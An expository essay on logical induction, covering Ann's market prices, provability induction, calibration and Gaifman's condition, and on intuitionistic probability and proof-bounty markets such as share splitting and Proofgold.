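### Ahead of the proofs

Consider a program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input but takes longer and longer to run as the input grows. Suppose the axioms can't prove the general claim that it never outputs anything else. They can still prove the claim for any single input, because running the program on that input amounts to a proof. Let φₙ be the sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*". φₙ is quick to write down, but proving it may take a very long time.

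Garrabrant and colleagues' *provability induction* theorem covers any sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, … that an efficient program can write out. Ann's price for φₙ on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows, however late the proofs come. If the sentences are all refutable instead, her price approaches $0.

The proof of this theorem uses a trader who buys a share of φₙ on day *n* if it costs less than, say, 95 cents. She waits for φₙ to be proved, collects her dollar and then looks for the next cheap sentence. Each round earns her at least 5 cents, and she never holds more than one share at a time, so Ann can't underprice the sentences forever. But the profits can come very slowly. If the proof of φₙ arrives on day 10ⁿ, she buys φ₁ on day 1 and collects on day 10, then buys φ₁₀ and waits until day ten billion. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a cleverer trader would profit sooner, but their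 proof only requires that the profits never stop.

They compare Ann to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received formulas without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. In their account, once Hardy had verified enough of the formulas, he began to trust new ones that he was still far from being able to prove.

"Logical Induction" says that Ann learns such a pattern "in a timely manner". This means that for any margin of error, such as one cent, there is a day *N* such that, on every later day *n*, Ann's price for the *n*th sentence is within that margin of the right value. The definition puts no limit on *N* and doesn't require anyone to be able to work it out, so Ann's prices may take a long time to become this accurate.

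Matching sentence *n* with day *n* is only a convention. The even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences each form an efficient sequence, so Ann eventually learns to believe two new sentences a day. By the same reasoning, she learns to be right about sentence *n*² by day *n*. A further theorem shows that she doesn't forget. If the prices she eventually settles on for a sequence follow an efficient pattern, then once *n* is large enough, her price for φₙ is close to that pattern on day *n* and every day after.

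Ann also learns how uncertain sentences constrain each other. She may have no idea whether the program will output 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*, but the prices of the three possibilities on day *n* must add up to about a dollar once *n* is large. If they were 30, 30 and 20 cents, a trader could buy one share of each for 80 cents and be certain to collect a dollar. Similarly, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, Ann learns to make the seven prices add up to about $3. Individual prices can still change as evidence comes in, but the total hardly moves. Good and Hacking had no way to require this before the reasoner had proved anything about the individual sentences.

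### Digits that look random

Provability induction does not cover a sequence that mixes true and false sentences with no visible pattern. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the *n*th sentence is "the digit of π at the *n*th position given by the Ackermann function is a 7". The function grows so fast that calculating these digits soon becomes hopeless.

They call such a sequence *pseudorandom* with frequency 10 per cent if no efficient rule can pick out an endless part of it whose long-run proportion of true sentences differs from 10 per cent. The rule may consult Ann's prices. If the sequence is pseudorandom in this sense, her price for the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches 10 cents.

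If her price kept dropping to 6 cents, a trader could buy a share each time it did. By the definition of pseudorandomness, about one in ten of these shares pays a dollar, so the trader gains 4 cents a share on average. The trader limits the risk by never holding more than one unsettled share. Good's axiom permitted a price of 85 cents, at which a trader could make even more by selling.

The theorem applies only if no efficient program can predict even some of the digits. If one could, Ann would have to learn the pattern instead of settling on 10 cents. A sequence containing only theorems is pseudorandom with frequency 100 per cent, because every selection from it contains only true statements. Provability induction is therefore a special case of this theorem, and the same trader enforces both.

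### How often an 80 per cent price comes true

A weather forecaster is *well calibrated* if it rains on about 80 per cent of the days for which she gives an 80 per cent chance of rain. Logical inductors have a version of this property. Suppose that, in an efficiently written sequence of sentences that the axioms can decide, Ann prices infinitely many near 80 cents on their day. If the proportion of these that are true converges, it converges to about 80 per cent. If it converged to 60 per cent, a trader could sell a small amount whenever the price was near 80 cents and gain about 20 cents a share in the long run.

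The proportion of true sentences doesn't always settle. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each cluster are all true or all false, depending on one remote digit of π. Someone who can't predict the digits should price each sentence at 50 cents. But if the cluster of 1,000 is true, at least 90 per cent of the sentences so far are true, and if the next 10,000 are false, the proportion drops to 10 per cent or less. Her record looks terrible most of the time, even though her prices are sensible. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the proportion keeps returning close to the range of her prices. If the digits are unpredictable, a stronger version of the theorem on pseudorandom sequences still gives a price of 50 cents for each sentence.

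A forecaster can also fake calibration. If it has rained on too few of her "80 per cent" days, she can repair her record by giving 80 per cent to a few days on which she is sure it will rain. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove the stronger result that no efficient rule can select sentences on which Ann's prices are too high, or too low, by a steady average amount. Here, too, they have to allow for averages that never settle. That exception disappears if an efficient program can find out how each selected sentence turned out before Ann has to price the next one, and her average error on the selected sentences then approaches zero.

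### Prices about prices

Ann also learns to price statements about her own prices. Suppose φ costs 65 cents today. The sentence "today's price of φ is between 60 and 70 cents" is then true, as a trader can see from the price list. If that sentence costs only 80 cents, the trader buys it and waits for the deductive process to recompute Ann's list and confirm it. Over a sequence of such sentences, Ann's price for the true ones approaches $1 and her price for the false ones approaches zero. Garrabrant and colleagues have to exclude prices very close to 60 or 70 cents, because no continuous order can switch exactly at the boundary. The excluded margin shrinks over time.

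If the self-referring sentence whose price approaches 50 cents is rewritten with a threshold of 80 cents, its price ends up near 80 cents instead. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how confident you are that, at ten tomorrow morning, your confidence in this very claim will be below 80 per cent. Your confidence can only settle at a level so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell whether the scan will show it above or below.

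Ann's prices also agree with what she expects them to be later. We can estimate what she expects using a bundle that contains a tenth of a share in each of ten sentences, from "φ will cost more than 0 cents on day 1,000" to "φ will cost more than 90 cents on day 1,000". The bundle pays the price of φ on that day, rounded up to the next ten cents, so its cost today is roughly the price Ann expects.

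Suppose φ costs 40 cents today and the bundle costs 70. A trader buys φ and sells the bundle, which leaves her 30 cents. On day 1,000 she sells φ at that day's price. The proceeds cover her debt on the bundle, except for at most 10 cents of rounding, so she keeps at least 20 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues use finer bundles over time and prove that the gap between the two prices approaches zero. So in the long run, Ann doesn't give a sentence a probability of 40 per cent while expecting to give it 70 per cent next month.

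A logical inductor also trusts the particular prices it may set later. Suppose claim A, that φ will cost more than 95 cents on day 1,000, costs 20 cents today. Claim B, that φ is true *and* A is true, should then cost at least 19 cents. If B costs only 10, a trader can buy one share of B and sell 0.95 shares of A for 19 cents. If φ costs 95 cents or less on day 1,000, both claims are worthless and she keeps 9 cents. If φ costs more, she sells a share of φ for enough to pay the 95 cents she owes on A. If φ then turns out true, she owes a dollar on that share, and her share of B pays her a dollar.

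Such trust would be a mistake for some sentences. If φ is "the price of this sentence on day 1,000 is below 50 cents" and Ann learns that the price that day will be exactly 50 cents, she should conclude that φ is false. The theorem allows for this because it replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one. Ann gives φ almost no chance when she learns the exact price, but about an even chance when she learns only that it will be extremely close to 50 cents.

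### How long it takes

All these theorems describe what happens after some unknown day. Ann could price every sentence at zero for the first trillion days, then switch to a logical inductor's prices, and her market would still meet the criterion. Traders would win a lot of money from her before the switch, but each can win only a finite amount in finitely many days.

No program can calculate, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which Ann's price stays within that margin of $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any logical inductor over a theory that can describe computation. If such a program existed, a second program could use it to test whether any sentence φ is a theorem. The second program would search for a proof of φ while checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether Ann's price stays within the margin after the calculated day. If φ is a theorem, the search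 finds a proof. If not, the price of φ settles somewhere below $1, so it eventually fails one of the checks. The second program would therefore get an answer for every sentence, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies is impossible.

This result rules out a single formula for all sentences. Useful rates might still exist for narrower classes of sentences, and Garrabrant and colleagues suggest studying how computing time per day trades off against the number of days needed. They don't offer their algorithm for practical use, but compare it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method for predicting observations. No computer can run that method, but it helped inspire practical ones that combine many predictors and give more weight to the accurate ones.

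Ann also can't choose what to think about. An engineer who needs to know by Friday whether an equation has a stable solution can't ask her to concentrate on it. She works through the traders' orders, whatever sentences they concern, and never weighs the benefit of more thought against the time and effort it takes. In 1967, Savage asked for a theory that takes that time and effort into account.

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and ten more followed. The algorithm fails on efficiency, on directing its own reasoning and on certainty about universal claims. They say it is unclear whether it has the remaining two properties. One is giving sensible answers to impossible suppositions, such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem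 were false. The other is counting old evidence in favor of a new theory that explains it, as physicists did when Einstein's theory of gravity explained the long-known drift in Mercury's orbit.

### Other ways to compute the prices

Even if someone computes unexploitable prices without simulating any traders, some market of efficient traders would have produced the same prices. Ben and Clara can illustrate the argument. Their combined demand for φ is 3 − 5*p*, so a market with only the two of them clears at 60 cents. Suppose the prices we want to reproduce include 45 cents for φ.

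Now a third trader, Max, joins the market. He takes the opposite side of whatever Ben and Clara want at each price and also orders 0.45 − *p* shares for himself. The three traders' total demand is therefore 0.45 − *p*, which is zero only at 45 cents, so the market now clears at that price.

This trick would reproduce any prices, even absurd ones, if Max had unlimited money. At the clearing price he loses whatever the other traders gain. If one of them can exploit the prices, Max's losses grow without limit and no allowance is large enough. If none of them can, each trader's winnings are limited. Ann can then scale the traders down so that these limits add up to a finite sum, and Max can keep trading forever on a finite allowance. But to choose the scales, she needs to know how much each trader could ever win, which may be impossible to calculate in advance. The argument therefore shows that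 a suitable market exists, but not how to build it.

### The price of exact coherence

Ann's prices are only approximately coherent on any day. Exact coherence would take a lot of computation, even for sentences that involve no arithmetic. In *Betting Boolean-Style*, Fortnow, Kilian and colleagues (2003) studied an auctioneer who accepts bids on events combined with "and", "or" and "not", and wants to match them without risk. If one bidder will pay 30 cents for "it rains and the train is late" and another will sell "it rains" for 20, the auctioneer can match them and keep at least 10 cents, as the bookmaker did with Ann's shares in the queen of hearts and a red card.

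A risk-free match is a Dutch book against the bidders as a group, so looking for one means checking whether their prices are coherent. This is difficult because the number of possible outcomes doubles with every event, exceeding 10⁹⁰ for 300 events. Fortnow and colleagues prove that matching is co-NP-complete if bidders will accept part of an order. The time needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of events in the worst case, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. If bidders insist on all or nothing, the problem is probably harder still. Even deciding whether two given bids match is hard in the worst case.

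These are worst cases, and many sets of bids may be easy to match. Partial orders also become manageable if the number of events grows only as the logarithm of the length of the bids. But to be exactly coherent every day, Ann would have to solve the hard cases too. The logical induction criterion lets her leave an inconsistency in place if no efficient trader can keep profiting from it. Ann's actual algorithm doesn't save time this way, since it checks every way of marking the day's sentences true or false, but the criterion doesn't require that check.

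### Every case seen, and still not certain

Logical inductors don't meet the condition, proposed by Gaifman in 1964, that a reasoner's confidence in a universal claim should approach certainty as she sees all its instances. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is a claim about infinitely many even numbers, and the deductive process can confirm it for them one by one.

Ann's opinion of her own axioms is an example. Suppose they are the axioms of Peano arithmetic and are consistent. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, her price on day *n* for "no proof of a contradiction has *f*(*n*) symbols or fewer" approaches $1. But her price for "there is no proof of a contradiction of any length" settles strictly between $0 and $1, because the axioms neither prove nor refute this sentence. The deductive process never rules out some worlds that contain extra "numbers" larger than all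 the ordinary ones, and one of these numbers might stand for a proof of a contradiction.

Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computable sequence of prices can satisfy Gaifman's condition, *non-dogmatism*, and a very weak form of coherence together. Non-dogmatism means that a sentence's price never converges to zero unless the axioms refute it.

A self-referring sentence shows how these demands conflict. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "Ann's price for G keeps falling arbitrarily close to zero". If G is false, its price stays above some amount from some day on, for example above one cent after day 1,000. That is a universal claim, and Ann can check each case by computing one day's price, so by Gaifman's demand her price for the claim approaches $1. But the claim contradicts G, so even weak coherence pushes the price of G towards zero, and it can't stay above one cent. G must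 therefore be true, so its price settles at zero. True axioms can't refute a true sentence, so Ann has violated non-dogmatism. Logical inductors meet the other demands but give up Gaifman's.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, examine the Gaifman condition, a stronger form of Gaifman's demand. For every property the language can express, it requires the price of "some number has this property" to equal the limit, as *n* grows, of the price of "one of the first *n* numbers has it". They prove that coherent prices over Peano arithmetic that meet this condition must be $1 for every true sentence of arithmetic and $0 for every false one.

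Their argument starts with properties of numbers that can be checked by calculation. If some number has such a property, the axioms prove that one does, so that claim costs $1. If no number has it, then for any finite list of numbers, the claim that one of them has it costs $0, and by the condition, so does the claim that some number has it. The same reasoning extends to claims with one more "all" or "some" at a time, until every true sentence costs $1 and every false one costs $0. Alfred Tarski had shown that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences. Arithmetic can describe any program and the limit of its outputs, so no program's outputs can converge to these prices.

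Mercier and colleagues trace the trouble to the natural assumption that every possible world contains the ordinary numbers and no others, which implies the Gaifman condition. When they drop this assumption and require only coherence with what the axioms prove, suitable prices exist. One way to construct them is to go through all sentences in order, accepting each one unless the axioms and the sentences accepted so far refute it. Accepted sentences cost $1 and the rest cost nothing, and averaging several such lists gives prices in between. No program can calculate these prices outright, but the prices are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can guess them and revise its guesses so that they eventually settle on the right values.

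They also prove that no coherent prices over arithmetic are computable. If a program could calculate such prices, another program could go through the sentences, choosing "true" or "false" for each so that all its choices so far had a combined price above zero. That program would produce consistent answers to every question in arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

The theorems of Mercier and colleagues have consequences for logical inductors, though their paper doesn't discuss them. Ann's price list on any one day is computable, so it can't be fully coherent. Her limit prices are coherent and limit-computable, and by the new theorem no better design could make them computable. Mercier and colleagues conclude that limit-computable probabilities are useless for finite beings, because nobody knows at any finite stage how close the current guess is, or even whether it is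 too high or too low.

This criticism applies fully to Ann's limit prices. It applies less to her daily prices, which she can calculate exactly and which satisfy many logical relationships before they are proved. However, she never knows when her daily prices have become reliable. Mercier and colleagues end by calling for a computable probability function that learns logic over time. They suggest spreading probability over "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that may contradict each other. Ann already values shares in such worlds, including some where a digit is both even and odd.

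## Prices under intuitionistic logic

Ann allows worlds in which a digit of π is both even and odd, but not worlds in which a sentence and its negation are both false. Exactly one of the two is true in every propositionally consistent world, so her prices for the pair approach a total of $1. This holds even for an independent sentence A. Her prices might settle at 60 cents for A and 40 cents for not-A, although nobody will ever learn which share was worth the dollar.

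Abram Demski objects that the designers built this total into the market. In an early draft of the 2016 paper, a trader with a fifth of a share in a sentence and a fifth of a share in its negation could sell both to the market maker for 20 cents. The published version gets the same effect by valuing shares in worlds. Both versions make classical logic a rule of the market, so the fact that Ann's limit prices obey classical probability is no evidence that a good reasoner should.

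### When a bet may never pay

Suppose shares pay only on proof, and Ann prices A at 30 cents and not-A at 20. By the Dutch book argument, this is a mistake, because a bookmaker can buy one share of each for 50 cents and collect a dollar.

| | The bookmaker collects | The bookmaker's total |
|---|---|---|
| Someone proves A | $1 | $0.50 |
| Someone refutes A | $1 | $0.50 |
| Nobody ever does either | $0 | –$0.50 |

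The argument works only if something guarantees that the third line can't happen. Otherwise, the bookmaker has made an ordinary gamble. Half of the old rule still holds, which is that Ann's two prices can't total more than $1. If they did, the bookmaker could sell her both shares and profit on every line.

*From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* (Weatherson, 2003) gives the example of two bets about O. J. Simpson, one that he murdered his former wife and one that he did not. A criminal court acquitted him and a civil court held him liable for her death, so neither verdict settles the matter. The winning bet pays a dollar plus interest from the day of the bet, so a long wait costs the bettor nothing. Still, a sensible person might offer less than 50 cents for each bet, because quite possibly nobody will ever find out whether he did it.

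This point comes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who added that a Dutch book argument doesn't answer it, because that argument assumes that one of the two bets must win, which is what is in dispute. Harman thought it would be a mistake to adopt intuitionistic logic, though. He used the point against philosophers who hoped to explain logic in terms of probability.

A defender of the classical market can reply that its prices were never meant to measure the chance of a proof. The forum post *betting on what is un falsifiable and un verifiable* describes Ann's market maker as always willing to swap a share of A plus a share of not-A for $1, even when A is independent. This makes the price of A a price for its truth. Anyone who cares about proofs can trade the sentence "A has a proof" instead. Since "A has a proof" and "not-A has a proof" may both be false, their prices can add up to less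 than $1 even under classical logic.

The substitute is imperfect because axioms like Peano's never refute "A has a proof", even when A is independent of them. Inconsistent axioms prove everything, so proving that A has no proof would also prove the axioms consistent, and such axioms can't prove their own consistency. Ann would therefore keep paying something for a share in "A has a proof" even though no proof exists.

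The reply should satisfy someone who thinks that A has a truth value that no one can know. But an intuitionist, who asserts nothing without a proof, will feel that the reply assumes the answer.

### Probability without excluded middle

Weatherson's own proposal keeps the laws of probability and changes the logic underneath them. For any chosen logic, the probabilities must meet four conditions:

- A sentence that entails every other sentence has probability 0.
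- A theorem of the logic has probability 1.
- If A entails B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).
- Pr(A) + Pr(B) = Pr(A or B) + Pr(A and B).

None of these conditions involves negation, but in classical logic they still imply that the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1. When B is not-A, the right-hand side of the last condition is 1 + 0, because "A or not-A" is a theorem and "A and not-A" is a contradiction. Intuitionistic logic lacks that theorem, so the total can be anything from 0 to 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic*, intuitionistic propositional logic is a proper part of classical propositional logic, so every classical assignment of probabilities, with its total of 1, also meets the intuitionistic conditions.

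Suppose Ann thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will prove A, a 20 per cent chance that someone will refute it and a 50 per cent chance that neither will ever happen. Then Pr(A) is 0.3 and Pr(not-A) is 0.2. A share in "A or not-A" pays only if someone proves or refutes A, so Pr(A or not-A) is 0.5. The fourth condition holds because 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 + 0.

Weatherson defines conditional probability in the usual way, as Pr(A and C) divided by Pr(C). If C is "A or not-A", then "A and C" amounts to A, and the results are

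Pr(A given C) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and Pr(not-A given C) = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

So on the supposition that someone settles A, Ann's opinions are classical again.

Other critics of standard probability had also wanted to allow low confidence in both a sentence and its negation. The statistician Glenn Shafer held that someone with no evidence either way should have a degree of belief of zero in both. But Shafer and others still assigned 1 to "A or not-A", so they had to give up the rule that the probabilities of incompatible sentences add. Weatherson thinks this rule is well worth keeping, and intuitionistic logic lets him keep it.

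Some trades that were safe in the original market become risky. The trader who bought a tenth of a share of φ for 4 cents and sold a tenth of a share of "not not φ" for 5 is no longer guaranteed her 1-cent profit. Intuitionistically, someone might derive a contradiction from "not φ", which proves "not not φ", without finding a proof of φ. She would then owe 10 cents and collect nothing, for a net loss of 9 cents.

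Classically, learning A can never make "not both A and B" more probable, but under intuitionistic logic it can. Suppose Clara gives a 40 per cent chance to establishing A and refuting B, a 10 per cent chance to establishing both, and a 50 per cent chance to establishing nothing about either. "Not both A and B" has probability 0.4, but given A it rises to 0.8. David Jehle and Weatherson used this difference to defend the view that an appearance can justify a belief without help from other beliefs. The classical result is a problem for that view because, if A is "the wall looks red" and B is "a red lamp is shining on a white wall", the red look makes it less likely that the lamp isn't fooling Clara. Smith criticises the defence in *Intuitionistic Probability and the Bayesian Objection to Dogmatism*.

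### A Dutch book argument for the new rules

Weatherson also proves a betting theorem for these probabilities. He models inquiry as a branching tree, following a construction by the logician Saul Kripke. Each point is a stage that inquiry might reach, and every later stage keeps what the earlier ones established. A bet on A pays at the stages where someone knows A, and a bet on "A or B" pays only where a bet on A or a bet on B does. The bettors can't assume that inquiry will ever move beyond its present stage.

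Ann's valuations are incoherent if she values one list of bets above another that is certain to pay at least as much. By the theorem, she avoids this exactly when her prices meet the four conditions under intuitionistic logic. For instance, if she breaks the fourth, she values the list "A, B" differently from the list "A or B, A and B", even though the same number of bets pays on each list at every stage of every tree.

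For the other direction, repeated use of the fourth condition shows that the prices of three bets add up to the price of "at least one is true", plus the price of "at least two are true", plus the price of "all three are true". If the first list always pays at least as much as the second, then "at least two of the second list are true" entails "at least two of the first list are true", and the same holds for every other number. So, by the third condition, Ann can't value the second list more highly than the first.

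Requiring only that probabilities add for incompatible sentences is enough in classical logic but too weak in intuitionistic logic. Under that rule, Ann can price "p or q" at a dollar while she prices p, q and "p and q" at nothing. A bookmaker could then sell her a share of "p or q" for a dollar and take a share each of p and q from her for free. If he had to pay out on "p or q", he could cover it with what he collected on the other two shares.

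The theorem assumes that the value of a list is the sum of the values of its bets, which Weatherson calls unrealistic. The rule about unsettled bets matters more, because it fixes what the prices mean. Dietz (2010), in *On Generalizing Kolmogorov*, objects to Weatherson's treatment of another logic, supervaluationism, which philosophers use for vague sentences, and distinguishes three ways to pay on a sentence with no truth value. In Ann's example they give three pairs of prices:

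| If nobody ever settles A, each share | Price of A | Price of not-A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays nothing | $0.30 | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| Pays 50 cents | $0.55 | $0.45 | $1.00 |
| Returns its purchase price | $0.60 | $0.40 | $1.00 |

Dietz prefers the first rule for supervaluationism because it is the only one under which a sentence never costs more than something it entails. The last rule gives the same prices as conditioning on "A or not-A". Ann has the same opinion about future proofs on all three lines, so we can infer little about her logic from the total without knowing the terms of the bet.

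### An intuitionistic inductor

Weatherson's bettors are still logically omniscient, but about intuitionistic logic instead of classical logic. A reasoner with limited time needs something like a logical inductor for intuitionistic logic.

According to Demski, Sam Eisenstat has devised a version of logical induction for intuitionistic logic. In it, the prices of a sentence and its negation need not add up to $1, and some other laws of classical probability also fail. Conditioning on "S or not-S" restores classical probabilities, as in Ann's example. Demski's short description is the only public record of this version, and no construction or proof has been published to confirm these properties.

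Much of the 2016 construction would seem to carry over if Ann valued shares at stages of inquiry instead of in worlds. To search for her prices, she would need a mechanical test of which combinations of shares in finitely many sentences can pay out together, and intuitionistic propositional logic has one. The rest of the proof doesn't use what the sentences mean.

In a market like that, the total for an independent sentence could not stay at $1 or even approach it. A trader could sell one share in A and one in not-A when the total first reaches 50 cents, a second pair at 75 cents, a third at 87.5 cents and so on. If someone settles A, she owes $1 on each pair and loses 50 cents on the first, 25 on the second and 12.5 on the third, so her total loss never exceeds $1. While A is still open, she owes nothing and has kept at least 50 cents from every pair. If the total approached $1, she would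 sell pairs forever and exploit Ann. Weatherson's conditions permit a total of exactly $1 for any sentence, so the ban on exploitation would be stricter here. Whether Eisenstat's inductor works this way is not known.

### Splitting shares between mathematicians

*Are mathematicians just not trying hard enough?*, a forum post by DaemonicSigil, proposes the same exchange as Weatherson's theorem, "A, B" for "A or B, A and B", as a practical trading rule. The post adapts an earlier scheme by John Wentworth for buying proofs through a market. It was a response to the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis. The prize goes to whoever completes the proof, so a mathematician who finds a hard intermediate step has no financial reason to publish it.

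Anyone can buy a share in a true statement such as "1 + 1 = 2" from the market for $1, or sell one back. Shares in a contradiction are free. A trader who can prove two sentences equivalent may exchange a share in one for a share in the other, so a share in any theorem is worth $1 to someone with a proof. The last rule, *logical share splitting*, lets a trader exchange one share each in A and B for one share each in "A and B" and "A or B", or the reverse.

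| | A and B, separately | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay | $2 | $1 | $1 |
| Only one pays | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Neither pays | $0 | $0 | $0 |

These rules are enough to turn any collection of shares into any other that has the same value in every classical case. Ordinary prediction markets could use them too. Someone who wants to bet $100 on one claim if the Republicans win and $100 on another if they lose normally has to put up $200, although one of the bets will be cancelled. With splitting, $100 buys 100 shares in a Republican win and 100 in a loss, and each set can finance one of the bets.

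The rules also let people combine proofs without planning to. Suppose Alice can prove A, Bob can prove that A implies B, and a share in B costs 60 cents. Alice can prove that not-A is a contradiction, so she makes shares in it for nothing and sells one to Bob for 20 cents. Bob buys a share in B and exchanges the two shares for one in "not-A and B", which is worthless, and one in "not-A or B". In classical logic, "not-A or B" is equivalent to "A implies B", so he cashes that share for a dollar. Alice and Bob each gain 20 cents, which together equal the 40 cents by which B was underpriced.

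### How cancelling defeats a bounty

Suppose a sponsor wants A settled either way. The sponsor offers a pair of shares, one in A and one in not-A, for 99 cents, hoping that buyers will look for a proof or a refutation to earn the one-cent profit. But a buyer can exchange the pair for a share in "A and not-A", which is worthless, and a share in "A or not-A", which by excluded middle is equivalent to "1 + 1 = 2". She then sells the second share back for a dollar, making a cent without learning anything about A.

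A commenter on DaemonicSigil's follow-up post, *Logical Share Splitting*, asked why this was a problem, since cancelling keeps the two prices at a total of a dollar, which lets people read them as probabilities. DaemonicSigil replied that it matters a little to sponsors. Even when the pair costs a full dollar, someone with a proof can profit if A is trading at 50 cents. But when everyone already expects A to be true and only the proof is missing, A costs nearly a dollar, which leaves almost nothing to pay for the work of proving it.

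DaemonicSigil's first idea was to sell shares in "A has a proof" and "not-A has a proof", which don't cancel because neither is the negation of the other. One drawback is that someone might prove that a proof exists without producing it. The scheme also looked complicated to implement.

The follow-up post removes excluded middle instead. A holder of "A or not-A" can still split it into A and not-A, but it is no longer equivalent to a true statement, and only someone who can prove A or prove not-A can cash it. A sponsor can now sell pairs for, say, 40 cents and lose 60 cents on each only if a proof or refutation turns up, which is what the sponsor wanted to pay for. Anyone can still exchange a dollar for the less valuable "A or not-A" and split that into A and not-A. If the two prices came to more than a dollar, people would make pairs and sell them, so the prices can total at most $1.

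### Alice and Bob trade again

Dropping excluded middle spoils Bob's earlier trade. He can prove that A implies B, but intuitionistically this does not prove "not-A or B", since that would require a proof of B or a refutation of A. He needs another route. This time B costs 80 cents, and he proceeds as follows:

1. He buys a share in B for 80 cents.
2. He exchanges it for a share in "B, and either A or not-A". This sentence is stronger than B, so the exchange may throw away value and he can't reverse it.
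3. He rewrites the new sentence as "B and A, or B and not-A", which is equivalent.
4. He takes a free share in the contradiction "B and A, and B and not-A".
5. He uses the splitting rule in reverse to turn these two shares into one in "B and A" and one in "B and not-A".
6. Since he can prove that A implies B, "B and A" is equivalent to A for him, and he exchanges it for a share in A.
7. He sells the share in A for 90 cents.

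Alice buys the share, supplies her proof of A and collects a dollar. She and Bob have each gained 10 cents, which together equal the 20 cents by which B was underpriced. Alice doesn't need to know that Bob was interested in B. She may only have seen an offer of A for 90 cents.

Another commenter pointed out that Bob could skip most of these steps. His proof shows that A is at least as strong as B, so a market that accepts one-way exchanges could let him swap B for A directly. DaemonicSigil agreed but noted that the long route leaves Bob with a share in "B and not-A". That share is worthless in this example because A is true. If Bob were less sure of A, he might want to keep the share in case someone refuted A and proved B by other means.

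The splitting rule itself still holds under intuitionistic logic. Each of the two sentences may now be proved, refuted or neither, which makes nine cases. The table above already covers all nine, because a share pays nothing whether its sentence is refuted or unsettled.

Another classical rule does fail. It exchanges a share in not-A and a share in B for a share in "not-A and B" and a share in "A implies B". In classical logic, both pairs always pay the same amount. But someone may prove that A implies B while A and B both remain unsettled. The rule would then turn two shares that would never have paid anything into a dollar. The simplest case is when B is A. "A implies A" needs no evidence, so the rule would turn a share in not-A and a share in A into a dollar, and the sponsor's bounty would be lost again.

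### What a sponsor gets for the money

In the first post, DaemonicSigil counts it as an advantage that traders must show their proofs to the market's operator before they can cash their shares. A commenter on the follow-up post objected that Alice and Bob then still depend on a central authority that knows both their proofs. DaemonicSigil agreed and suggested that cryptography might help, but didn't work out how. A commenter on the first post asked how the proofs would become public. A trader who can prove a theorem usually earns more by keeping the proof secret, and DaemonicSigil conceded that people might be sure of a theorem only because its price was high. The operator could publish each proof after 10 or 20 years, but that would be poor value for a sponsor who wanted to read it.

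*Plausibly Factoring Conjectures*, a rival proposal, criticises share trading because participants can profit from each other's mistakes and can't see much of what the others are doing. It replaces shares with bounties held in escrow. For example, Bob may privately register a proof that P and Q together imply a theorem, then offer bounties for proofs of P and Q. Once others have proved both, the system publishes his proof and pays him the bounty on the theorem.

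The authors admit that Bob can lose money under this scheme. Suppose the bounty on "P and Q" is $10, and he offers $3 for P and $4 for Q. If someone quickly proves P but Q turns out to be false, Bob pays $3 and never receives the $10. In the share market, Bob received his 10 cents as soon as he sold the share in A, and the buyer bore the risk that no proof of A would appear.

Proof bounties already exist on Proofgold, a cryptocurrency launched in 2020 whose users publish machine-checked mathematics. Its logic is intuitionistic, and a bounty on a statement goes to whoever proves the statement or its negation. Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban (2025) report in *Payment Channels with Proofs* that users had placed more than 13,000 bounties by early 2025 and collected almost 3,000. Because bounties aren't shares and only a proof releases the money, they can't be cancelled against anything.

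Publishing a proof on Proofgold takes about a day, partly because authors must register it in advance to stop others from stealing it. Brown and colleagues therefore built a faster arrangement, a bet between two users with a deadline. Someone who wants a proof stakes 50 coins that none will appear in time, and a would-be prover stakes 10 coins that one will. The winner takes all 60, so the stakes imply a one-in-six probability that a proof will appear in time. Someone who secretly had a proof would be willing to stake much more, which would raise the implied probability.

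The deadline restores the guarantee that the Dutch book argument needs. On Friday, anyone can check whether someone has published a proof of A, except during a period of about two days when both sides may be able to claim the money. The prices of "a proof by Friday" and "no proof by Friday" should therefore add up to one dollar, even for an intuitionist. But "a proof of A by Friday" and "a refutation of A by Friday" may both cost next to nothing.

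## Finding a logic in financial contracts

Garrabrant and colleagues built classical logic into their market, and Weatherson's bettors also start with a logic chosen for them. Abram Demski instead tried to derive a logic from a market. In two forum posts from November 2025, called *Market Logic*, he describes a market that can trade goods of any kind and asks which exchanges would always be safe. The safe exchanges follow a logic that Jan Łukasiewicz and Alfred Tarski published in 1930, in which statements can be partly true. Demski does not fully define the market or prove that no trader can exploit it.

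### Goods that nobody has to settle

A good in this market only needs a price between $0 and $1 every day. It doesn't have to be a sentence, and nobody ever has to find out whether it is true. If Clara buys a good for 30 cents and it costs 40 the next day, she is 10 cents richer, even if the price keeps changing forever. Her net worth depends on today's prices, whereas in the 2016 market it depended on which worlds had not yet been ruled out. Demski allows an outside authority to fix the price of a good permanently, as a proof would, but the market can run without such an authority.

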